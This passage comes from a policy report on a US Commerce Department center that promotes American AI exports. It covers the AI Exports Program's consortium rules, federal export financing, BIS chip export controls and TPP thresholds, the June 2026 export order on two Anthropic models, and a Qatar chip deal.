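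That explanation could be useful because the rules are complicated and changing. Cloud software often needs security approval through FedRAMP. The day before Jawa spoke, Veterans Affairs said in a memo that contractors could win a bid without already having this approval, according to FedScoop's *Federal IT leaders to agencies*. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA issued a new contract clause for AI purchases around the end of September. Commerce may also create a department-wide purchasing agreement for AI, according to Federal News Network's *Commerce’s cloud BPA signals template for AI, post-quantum buys* (2026).

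The Center could also help agencies try products sooner. At the same GSA event, the outgoing federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said agencies needed a way to use new technology "before it goes to a year-long procurement exercise". He compared this to a private-sector incubator. Jawa's plan fits that idea, though an introduction from the Center would not exempt a company from security requirements or give it a contract.

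### Who would test the products

Commerce already has an office that evaluates AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI develops ways to measure how capable and secure leading models are. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that in April Commerce chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, to direct CAISI.

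CAISI also has an agreement with GSA, announced on 18 March, to improve the testing of AI on USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA and other agencies develop methods for checking the performance, security and functions of AI systems in the work that federal employees do. The methods will cover testing before and after an agency adopts a system. GSA expects the partnership to produce guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use.

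So it is unclear what would be left for the Center to evaluate. Jawa may have meant a much simpler check than CAISI's testing, such as finding out whether a product exists, what it does and which agency might use it. A commercial specialist could do that in a meeting. Measuring how often the stroke software misses a stroke, or whether an attacker could extract patient data from it, takes technical staff and a proper test, and ITA has not announced that the Center has either. Neither NIST's announcement nor MeriTalk's account of the talk connects CAISI with the Center, though it would make sense for the Center to send promising products to GSA to be tested with CAISI's methods.

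There is no public evidence that this second job has started, such as an agreement between GSA and the Center or a company that reached an agency this way. Jawa said Commerce was "very excited to partner with GSA on spinning up some of that functionality", which describes a plan. When the International Trade Administration updated the Center's page on 2 October, two months after the talk, the page's summary still described a gateway for exports only.

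The legal basis is also less clear than for exports. Section 4721 puts the Commercial Service's "primary emphasis" on promoting exports and protecting American business interests abroad, and helping a company sell to Veterans Affairs does neither. The word "primary" leaves room for other work, and Commerce may have other powers, but it has not published which ones it relies on.

### Can one office promote and evaluate the same companies?

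Each job helps with the other to some extent. Staff who prepare a company for export learn a lot about its product and could pass that knowledge to an agency looking for something similar. A company that wins a federal customer can also make a stronger case to foreign buyers.

But the Center would have reasons to judge products generously. Its first job is to increase American AI exports, and a poor evaluation could reduce a company's sales at home and abroad. Some of the companies would also be paying ITA for export services while the Center evaluated their products. A favorable evaluation might serve as the kind of endorsement that ITA says it doesn't give. If a foreign hospital heard that a US government office had "evaluated" the stroke software, it could easily assume that someone had tested it on patients' scans.

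How much this matters depends on how agencies use the Center's evaluation. If the Center only makes introductions, while GSA and the buying agency do their own checks, a bad recommendation wastes some of their time. If agencies start treating a recommendation as proof of quality, or won't consider companies without one, the Center will have power over which companies get federal business. It could then harm a good company by overlooking it, and it would most easily overlook companies far from San Francisco.

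Commerce could reduce the conflict by limiting the Center to introductions and letting GSA, CAISI and the agencies that will use the products judge their quality. CAISI and ITA both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so CAISI is not fully independent either, but its main work is measurement and it does not promote exports. Commerce could also publish the criteria the Center uses to choose companies, so that those it turns away can see why.

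## Export packages and federal financing

The Center's clearest formal duty is to receive proposals for the Exports Program, which Trump created through Executive Order 14320. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) makes the Center the "initial intake and coordination point" for proposals. The Secretary of Commerce, rather than the Center, chooses which proposals succeed, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

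If the Secretary designates a consortium's package, US officials can promote it to foreign governments and businesses. They can also help the companies deal with the agencies that issue export licenses and finance exports.

### The five layers

A standing package must include something from each of five layers. The table gives an example of each. The Dell and Salesforce examples come from packages that Commerce designated in November, which Revista E&N's *El Salvador* and Stan describe.

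| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Stores data and does the computing | Dell servers with Nvidia processors |
| Data pipelines and labeling | Collects, cleans and organizes the data that models use | Informatica's data management software |
| Models | Turn data into text, predictions or decisions | Salesforce's xGen models |
| Security | Protects the models, data and equipment | A firewall from Palo Alto Networks |
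| Applications | Apply AI to a particular job | Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans |

Cloud services count as hardware, so a consortium can rent out computing power instead of shipping servers. Salesforce's package runs on Hyperforce, the company's own cloud system. One company may cover several layers, as Salesforce does. The largest supplier in each layer by value must belong to the consortium, but smaller suppliers can be subcontractors.

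Commerce seems to apply the five-layer rule loosely. ITA wrote that it would interpret the layers "expansively", and the Dell-led package for El Salvador consists mainly of computing equipment and data infrastructure. According to Revista E&N, the consortium plans to add security products and applications later. A package may therefore be called "full-stack" while some of its layers are still only planned.

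The rules on national origin vary by layer. ITA presumes that the hardware meets them if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51% of its value. A package below that level can still qualify, which is important because many advanced chips come from Taiwan. A model's owner must be at least 51% American-owned and controlled. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. A consortium can use a foreign one if a qualifying American company installs, secures and supports it, but Commerce won't accept any from Chinese developers.

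In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. ITA calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". This lets Commerce include partner countries' leading AI companies, as Kratsios promised in India. The name is easy to confuse with "AI National Champions", a list of more than 25 companies that the administration is reportedly planning. According to IT之家, that list may include Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

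### Standing packages and single deals

A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers. It can apply without a buyer, and customers can later buy only the layers they want.

An on-demand consortium forms for one foreign deal and needs to supply only the layers that the deal requires. For example, if a foreign tax agency already has a data center and wants AI software to detect fraud, the consortium could supply the model, security and application without any servers.

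In March, the U.S. Department of Commerce described a single call for proposals that would cover both pre-set and on-demand consortia. The April notice covered only pre-set consortia and left on-demand consortia for later. The later rules will need to make clear who finds the deals. Commerce wrote in March that on-demand consortia would respond to opportunities "identified by the Program", but its *AI Consortia* page refers to an "identified export opportunity" without specifying who identifies it. This route will be much more useful to small exporters if companies can bring their own deals than if they have to wait for officials to announce one.

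### How a proposal becomes an official package

An anchor member leads each consortium, files the proposal and deals with the government. It must be an American company without a foreign parent, have experience selling abroad, and be able to manage work in several countries.

The anchor member files the proposal through the program's website. The proposal lists the members and their roles, describes the five layers, and explains who would build, own and run the system. It also identifies the foreign competition in each target market. The companies must disclose any hardware from Chinese suppliers, flag possible export control problems, and list the federal help they want. Letters from interested buyers are optional.

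The Center receives the proposal, and ITA aims to check within 14 business days that it is complete. Commerce can ask for more information before the proposal moves on.

The Exports Program's team at Commerce then consults the other departments for the substantive review. They consider security, whether the package complies with the program's rules, and whether it serves the goals of the executive order. There is no points system and no limit on the number of packages. The case for a package is generally stronger if American officials could influence a buyer who is choosing between US and Chinese technology.

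ITA aims for a decision within 60 days of finding a proposal complete. If the Secretary turns down a proposal, the consortium can revise and resubmit it with a short explanation of the changes.

A successful package goes on what officials call a "menu", a public list that US representatives show to foreign buyers. A listing does not commit anyone to buy. When a buyer is interested, US officials can arrange introductions and advocate for the package with the buyer's government. The companies can also ask for faster review of their export license applications and for referrals to federal financing agencies, but they still have to negotiate the contract themselves.

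Designation does not guarantee a sale, a license or any money. Even the priority treatment depends on officials deciding, case by case, that it is in the US interest. Commerce can also back a rival consortium, or a company outside the program, for the same deal. Companies pay their own application costs, and designation doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

### The first round

Commerce accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, Commerce announced the first 33 designated consortia. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal counted 19 anchor companies on the published list, several of which lead more than one consortium.

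The announcement came later than expected under ITA's original timetable. If a complete proposal arrived on the last day, the two review periods would have ended around 20 September, eight weeks before the announcement. Requests for more information may explain some of the delay.

If each application was for one package, Commerce has designated 42% of them so far. It is unclear how many of the other 45 it rejected and how many it is still reviewing, so this is not a final success rate.

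Commerce planned to open applications for on-demand consortia on 30 November. Whether it did so on time is also unclear.

### What "priority access" to financing means

Commerce does not have a fund for these packages. Under the April notice, priority access means "priority routing" of financing referrals, subject to each agency's legal powers and lending standards. Commerce can introduce a consortium to a federal lender and try to get its request reviewed sooner, but the lender decides whether to finance the deal.

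An interagency body, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, coordinates this help. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, an explanation of the program by the think tank America First Policy Institute, names three agencies that finance different parts of a project: the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), and the US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA).

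| Agency | What it offers | How it could help with a data center abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EXIM | Loans to foreign buyers, loan guarantees, export insurance | Lend the buyer money for American servers |
| DFC | Loans, guarantees, equity, political risk insurance | Buy a share of the company that will own the data center |
| USTDA | Feasibility studies and technical assistance | Pay for a study of the site, power supply and likely demand |

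With a guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the agency promises to cover some or all of the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. The borrower still owes the full amount. Equity is part ownership, so DFC could lose its investment if the project fails. Political risk insurance covers losses from events such as war or a government seizing the property.

### The Export-Import Bank

EXIM is the closest match for the Exports Program because its purpose is to finance American exports. It lends to foreign buyers and guarantees other lenders' loans to them. It also insures American exporters against customers who don't pay, and guarantees loans that cover exporters' costs until the buyer pays.

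Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) explains how these tools might apply to AI. EXIM could offer short- or medium-term insurance or repayment guarantees for cloud systems and cybersecurity products. A foreign data center, which takes much longer to pay for itself, could get a direct loan or a long-term guarantee.

By law, EXIM can finance a deal only if it has a "reasonable assurance of repayment". It is also supposed to fill gaps in private lending rather than compete with banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). It may therefore ask for evidence that the buyer couldn't get a reasonable commercial loan, or that a foreign government is financing a competitor. A rich buyer that can borrow easily may not qualify, even if Commerce favors the package.

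EXIM normally reduces its support when an export includes more foreign content. In May 2026 it launched the ExportAI initiative, since renamed ExportSI, which relaxes this rule for technology that Commerce has designated. Certain foreign parts now count toward the amount that EXIM can finance, and a simple statement from the exporter replaces detailed certification of content. EXIM says this increases its support by roughly one-third, or over $80 million, apparently in an example deal.

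This is a more concrete benefit than a referral. Many AI systems contain foreign-made chips, and under the new rule a buyer could borrow more of the purchase price through EXIM. But EXIM has kept its standards for repayment. Alper and Nellis also reported in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing* that Commerce must approve any licenses for sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, before EXIM can complete a financing deal.

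EXIM's legal authority to approve new deals expires on 31 December 2026, and Congress had not renewed it as of 1 December, according to *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If the authority lapses, EXIM can manage its existing loans but generally can't make new ones. Designated consortia would then lose new financing from the agency that has done the most to adapt its rules to them.

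### The Development Finance Corporation

DFC invests in projects abroad and brings in private money alongside its own. Congress renewed it in December 2025, so it doesn't depend on this year's vote. Its authority now lasts until December 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The same law raised the limit on DFC's total outstanding risk from $60 billion to $205 billion. That limit covers all of DFC's work, including farms and mines, and Congress has not set it aside for AI. Infobae's *La Corporación Financiera de Desarrollo Internacional de EE.UU. apunta a El Salvador* (2026) reports that DFC's chief executive, Ben Black, told a House committee in July that the agency was considering more than 340 deals worth $78 billion. He described countering Chinese influence in technology and telecommunications as a central aim.

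A country's income affects whether DFC can invest there. Before the renewal, DFC had to prioritize poorer countries, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. DFC could support projects in upper-middle-income countries under extra conditions, but in high-income countries it was largely limited to energy projects in Europe and Eurasia.

DFC can now use up to 10% of its limit, or $20.5 billion, for strategic projects in high-income countries, according to The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. This could let DFC support AI projects in places such as the Gulf states. The legal journal Lawfare describes a "dense thicket" of reports, certifications and notices to Congress that DFC must complete first. Commerce's designation doesn't remove any of these steps.

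### The Trade and Development Agency

USTDA helps earlier than the other two agencies, when a project may be little more than an idea. In developing and middle-income countries, it pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance on projects that could lead to purchases from American companies. A study might find, before anyone applies for a $200 million loan, that a city has enough demand for a data center but not enough electricity.

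USTDA does not finance construction. Even a favorable study leaves the buyer to find the money elsewhere, perhaps from EXIM or DFC.

### Deals so far

None of the three agencies appears to have financed a designated package yet. The nearest example is in El Salvador, where EXIM and DFC are discussing a data center that would use Dell and Nvidia technology. Revista E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador* reported in early December that the Salvadoran state would own it and construction could start in the first half of 2027.

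Both agencies said they had not committed any money, and Dell and Nvidia declined to comment. Salvadoran officials could not yet say how large the investment would be. Dell leads a designated consortium for the country, but in mid-November there was still no public evidence of a purchase contract. The project also seems to conflict with Trump's recent comments about discouraging American companies from building data centers abroad. The project shows how a package might reach the federal lenders, but it does not yet show that the program can complete a deal.

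EXIM has already guaranteed financing for one data center abroad, a $66 million deal in Côte d'Ivoire. The Congressional Research Service mentioned the deal in August, three months before Commerce designated any packages, so EXIM can support this kind of project without the Exports Program.

### What companies outside a consortium can get

A company doesn't have to join a consortium to export AI or get federal help. It can still use the Commercial Service, apply for export licenses in the ordinary way, and seek financing directly from EXIM. The bank has a separate program for technologies in which the United States competes with China, including AI. This program already has more flexible content rules than EXIM's ordinary financing.

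Under EXIM's *SUB-51% U.S. CONTENT CRITERIA*, a company whose export is less than 51% American must meet at least one of seven conditions and explain how the deal would create US jobs over the next three to five years. One condition is that the foreign project also involves a large amount of other American exports. The program's authority expires on 31 December unless Congress renews it.

EXIM already works with many small companies. Small business deals made up 87.7% of its transactions in fiscal year 2025, but only 19.4% of the money. By law, EXIM must make at least 30% of its financing authority available for small business exports, though companies might not use all of it.

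The hypothetical company with the stroke-detection software could ask EXIM to insure the payments if a foreign hospital wanted to pay over six months. The company would not need the other four layers or Commerce's designation.

### Does the program favor large companies?

The program's design makes it easier for large companies to lead. A small company is unlikely to have the foreign experience and staff to be an anchor member, and it may not want to spend money on a proposal with no buyer. The anchor companies in the first round include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Dell, which had large foreign businesses long before the Exports Program.

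This raises a question about public value as well as fairness. The Center for Data Innovation pointed out in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia already arrange large AI projects abroad through their normal sales channels. It urged Commerce to focus on strategically important or hard-to-enter markets and to avoid becoming a bottleneck for deals that don't need its help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly warned against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*.

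IFP, a think tank that also advised Commerce on the program, proposed dropping the consortium requirement for American companies that apply without foreign partners. This would reduce the work of forming a group, but a company with only one product would still need a way around the five-layer rule.

The list of anchor companies doesn't show how many small companies belong to the consortia. The rules set no minimum size for members, and a company can join several consortia. The stroke-detection company could supply the health application in a package led by a cloud provider and reach countries where it has no contacts. But the anchor member would decide whether to invite it, and might prefer to offer its own product.

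On-demand consortia should fit better, since they don't need all five layers. The stroke-detection company might team up with a cloud provider to serve one hospital group. But an on-demand consortium needs a specific deal, and finding a buyer is often the hardest part for a new exporter. The Center and the Commercial Service could help find one, at the ordinary fees.

Missing out on designation might not hurt such a company much. A hospital may not need a long-term government loan to buy software, and faster license reviews help only with products that need a license. The larger disadvantage may be that US officials abroad now have 33 packages to promote, which leaves them less time to find customers for a company that isn't in one.

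## Export licenses and the limits they set

The Center may help a company find a buyer, but if the product needs an export license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether the sale can go ahead.

Whether a product needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a code number. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) gives the example of a chip that needs a license to go to one country, whoever buys it, but can go to another without one unless the buyer or the use is restricted. The controls still apply after a product leaves the United States. A Malaysian company that resells American servers in Indonesia, or passes them to a new user inside Malaysia, may need a license from BIS.

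Many companies that come to the Center will probably never apply for an export license. The hypothetical stroke-detection software is unlikely to need one for most countries. The strictest controls cover advanced chips and the servers that contain them, so they matter most to consortia that ship hardware.

### How BIS decides an application

The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. BIS usually consults the Departments of State, War and Energy, then decides under a review policy set by its regulations. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter has to give BIS a strong reason to approve the license. A case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way.

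The table shows the policies for advanced chips and servers, as described in two law firms' guides, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

| Where the chips or servers are going | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, or companies based there | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some lower-performance chips for China and Macau |
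| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case by case |
| The United Arab Emirates and certain other countries, including Qatar | Presumption of approval |
| A data center anywhere that gives companies from restricted countries a large amount of computing power | Case by case |

"Restricted countries" here means Macau and the embargoed countries. Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Exports Program uses a shorter list of "countries of concern" from the 2026 defense authorization act: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The program's ownership rules cover a package's suppliers but not its customers, so a consortium could meet them and still need a license because its data center has a large Russian customer.

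The Bureau of Industry and Security can change a license review policy by issuing a new rule. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### What priority processing changes

The Department of Commerce promises designated consortia "prioritized processing for export license applications" at BIS. In its April call for proposals, the International Trade Administration more cautiously offered priority for "linked license applications as permitted by law and agency procedure". The word "linked" suggests the application must concern a sale of the designated package, so a member company probably couldn't use the priority for its other exports.

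BIS would start reviewing a designated consortium's application sooner, but under the same policy it applies to other companies. If a consortium and an outside company each apply to send the same servers to the same Malaysian buyer, BIS should ask both the same questions and reach the same decision, but the consortium should get its answer first.

A faster licensing decision could still help a lot. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) mentioned reports in April of large licensing backlogs and many staff departures at Commerce. A buyer who has already paid for a building and a power connection may not wait months for an American supplier. But Commerce has not published a target time for handling priority applications, and unless BIS adds staff, handling some applications sooner makes the others wait longer.

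ITA expects the export control details in consortia's proposals to make later license reviews more efficient, which may save the consortia some time.

### The November rule

Since October 2023, US rules have required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries in other countries. Many companies thought the rules still allowed renting. A Chinese company could pay a data center in Malaysia for time on the same chips and use them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of AI chips as demand in China fell.

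The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies must follow an interim final rule immediately, but BIS is taking comments until January and could still revise this one. According to Katten, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work. Some of the limits on what the Center can promote therefore come from outside the Commerce Department.

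The central provision is a worldwide license requirement. Sellers need a license to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data center that they know gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so the rule treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore the same as its parent.

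### How to calculate TPP

TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles this figure because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with.

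Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 757 H100s fall below the threshold and 758 exceed it. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers, according to the National Law Review article's estimates:

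| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. A site with 800 H100s exceeds it if a Chinese company rents them all, but a site with 50,000 H100s stays under it if none of its customers are restricted. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers that share resources or workloads.

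Small data centers may need a license for another reason. In the new rule, BIS wrote that its 2023 control had always covered chips bought on behalf of a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes chips for a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. A site with 200 H100s would be far below 12,000,000 TPP, but the seller could still need a license if a Chinese customer rented 150 of them. BIS advises companies that violated the control under this reading to report themselves.

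### What a seller must find out about customers

A chip seller usually knows who is buying its servers but may not know who will rent them. BIS now expects the seller to find out, so the seller must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and be able to give this information to BIS.

A seller can't protect itself by not asking. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

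The checks may have to go beyond the data center's own customers. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, that counts as providing computing power for the Beijing company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers or data centers the right to this much information, so they may have to renegotiate.

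A license can also become necessary after a lawful sale. If a data center takes on a large restricted customer two years after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even though the servers have not moved. Whoever has the servers is responsible, and a seller that ships without a license must warn the buyer about this.

Data centers that served large restricted customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to obtain, not just apply for, a license to continue serving them. The rule doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers this deadline, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the same 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

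The data center requirement has one exemption, for computing power used only by commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The seller must send BIS details of the arrangement. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it, because the rule's introduction seems to give recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license.

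The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can rent chips there without triggering this requirement.

### Five more countries that need a license

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Diversion means secretly sending the chips on to a buyer who couldn't lawfully get them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

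When BIS reviews these applications, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and whether its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists these criteria and notes that most of the usual license exceptions are unavailable.

The most useful exception covers buyers or users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. An American cloud company can receive servers in Malaysia without this license if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, products, quantities and computing power. The separate limit on restricted customers still applies to the company's data center.

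This exception favors packages in which an American company owns the data center. A Malaysian company that wants to own its data center now needs a license for the servers, while an American company that builds the same data center and rents capacity to Malaysians does not. Yet Michael Kratsios told foreign governments that AI sovereignty meant owning the technology.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

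With the same rule, BIS formally removed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Diffusion Rule had sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited chips, while countries under arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

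BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, summarized its reasons as burdens on industry, less innovation, and diplomatic trouble with partners who resented their "second-tier" status. BIS never enforced the rule, so removing it gives most sellers little new freedom, but they no longer have to plan for the possible return of its country allowances.

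BIS also ended a 2024 program under which it could approve a foreign data center in advance, so that suppliers didn't need a separate license for each shipment. A more general program of this kind remains. BIS kept the rule that its controls still apply after a foreign manufacturer puts a controlled chip into its own server.

### A hypothetical server sale to Malaysia

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a Malaysian telecom operator that is building a data center. The company contacted the Center, a commercial officer in Kuala Lumpur arranged the first meeting, and the operator is now ready to sign.

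The company first checks BIS's list and finds that the servers are controlled. It then checks the destination. Malaysia is one of the five added countries, and the operator has no American parent, so the company needs a license.

It then asks who will use the 800 chips. The operator's records show that most customers are Malaysian banks and manufacturers, but a software company in Singapore plans to rent 300 chips to train a language model. That company is a restricted customer because its parent is in Shenzhen, China. The 300 chips total 4,749,600 TPP, well below the threshold, and the company would use less than half of the data center.

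However, the same software company already rents 500 H100s at the operator's data center in Indonesia, and the two sites will share workloads. Together the sites would give the company access to 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP. The sale therefore also needs a license under the data center requirement, and the operator may need one for the chips it already has in Indonesia.

The operator could limit the customer to 257 chips at the new site, bringing the total to 757, just below the threshold. The seller would still need the license for Malaysia, and it would want a contract term that bars the operator from quietly renting the customer more chips later.

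BIS reviews the application case by case, and Malaysia's policies could affect the outcome. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such disclosure could make BIS more confident that the servers will stay where they are.

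If the sale is part of a designated package, BIS may reach the application sooner. The commercial officer can explain the delay to the operator and stay in contact, but can't promise a result.

### The order that withdrew two Anthropic models

Export controls can also stop a company from offering AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce imposed controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, citing national security. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the order a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5.

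Anthropic disabled both models, so American customers lost access too. One likely reason is that it could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to certain "trusted" US organizations. Four days later, it lifted the controls entirely. This followed what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) described as a review of the security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

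According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on releases of these and future models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

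The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of US export control law directly against AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted, at the administration's request but without an export control order. Based on these two cases, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both argue that the most advanced models now need government approval in practice, although the official framework is voluntary. Lawfare also described a "de facto" licensing system in October.

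In November, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's written control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Commerce could probably still issue another order like the one in June, since it imposed that one on a single company.

### The chip deal with Qatar

On 23 November, four days after the new chip rule took effect, Commerce announced that it would authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.

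Exports of advanced chips to Qatar have required a license since 2023, with a presumption of approval (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). The deal adds a total that both governments have agreed in advance, and security terms covering physical access to the chips, remote access and customer checks. BIS will monitor compliance. It is unclear from the announcement whether each shipment will still need its own license.

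The deal is very large by the standards of the earlier Diffusion Rule. If QAI's 100,000 chips were all H100s, they would amount to about twice the default allowance the rule would have given the whole country, and newer chips would raise the total further.

No public document shows that the Center was involved in either case. Commerce's announcement of the Qatar deal mentions neither the Center nor the Exports Program, and published accounts of the June order describe dealings between Anthropic, Lutnick and the government. The Center may have heard from worried companies in June, since Anthropic is based in the same city, but there is no evidence that it influenced the outcome.

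### Safer exports or an unreliable supplier

Supporters can argue that the controls make large exports possible. Officials would find it hard to approve 300,000 chips for the Gulf if the buyers could rent them to the Chinese military's suppliers. With customer checks and continuing supervision, Commerce can approve exports to Qatar and still claim to be protecting national security. The November rule also leaves many ordinary sales unrestricted. Katten notes that data centers in places such as Europe can still buy American hardware for ordinary customers.

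Critics think the controls make American supply look unreliable. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which creates "major uncertainty" for companies. The risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and speculated that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use. Foreign customers who depended on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks, whatever the motive.

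The criticism fits the June order better than the chip rule. A seller can calculate whether a customer exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, and a buyer can choose its own customers accordingly. Nobody could have checked Fable 5 in the same way, because Commerce had published no test for the model to pass and acted after Anthropic had released it. But the chip rule can also catch companies unaware. Under BIS's new reading of the 2023 control, some data centers may have been breaking the law for three years without realizing it.

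Some buyers also have more certainty than others. Qatar's government negotiated a figure that runs through 2028. A telecom operator in Malaysia depends on its supplier getting a license, but it can't know whether the supplier's next application will succeed, and BIS may still revise the licensing rule.

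## Whether the Center can raise exports

Nobody outside the Commerce Department can yet tell whether the Center has raised exports. No count of the companies it has helped, the buyers it has introduced or the sales that followed appears to have been published. In May, the department described the Center's purpose on the Exports Program's website without giving results. The August version of the International Trade Administration's page gave none either, and the July talk that MeriTalk covered was about plans.

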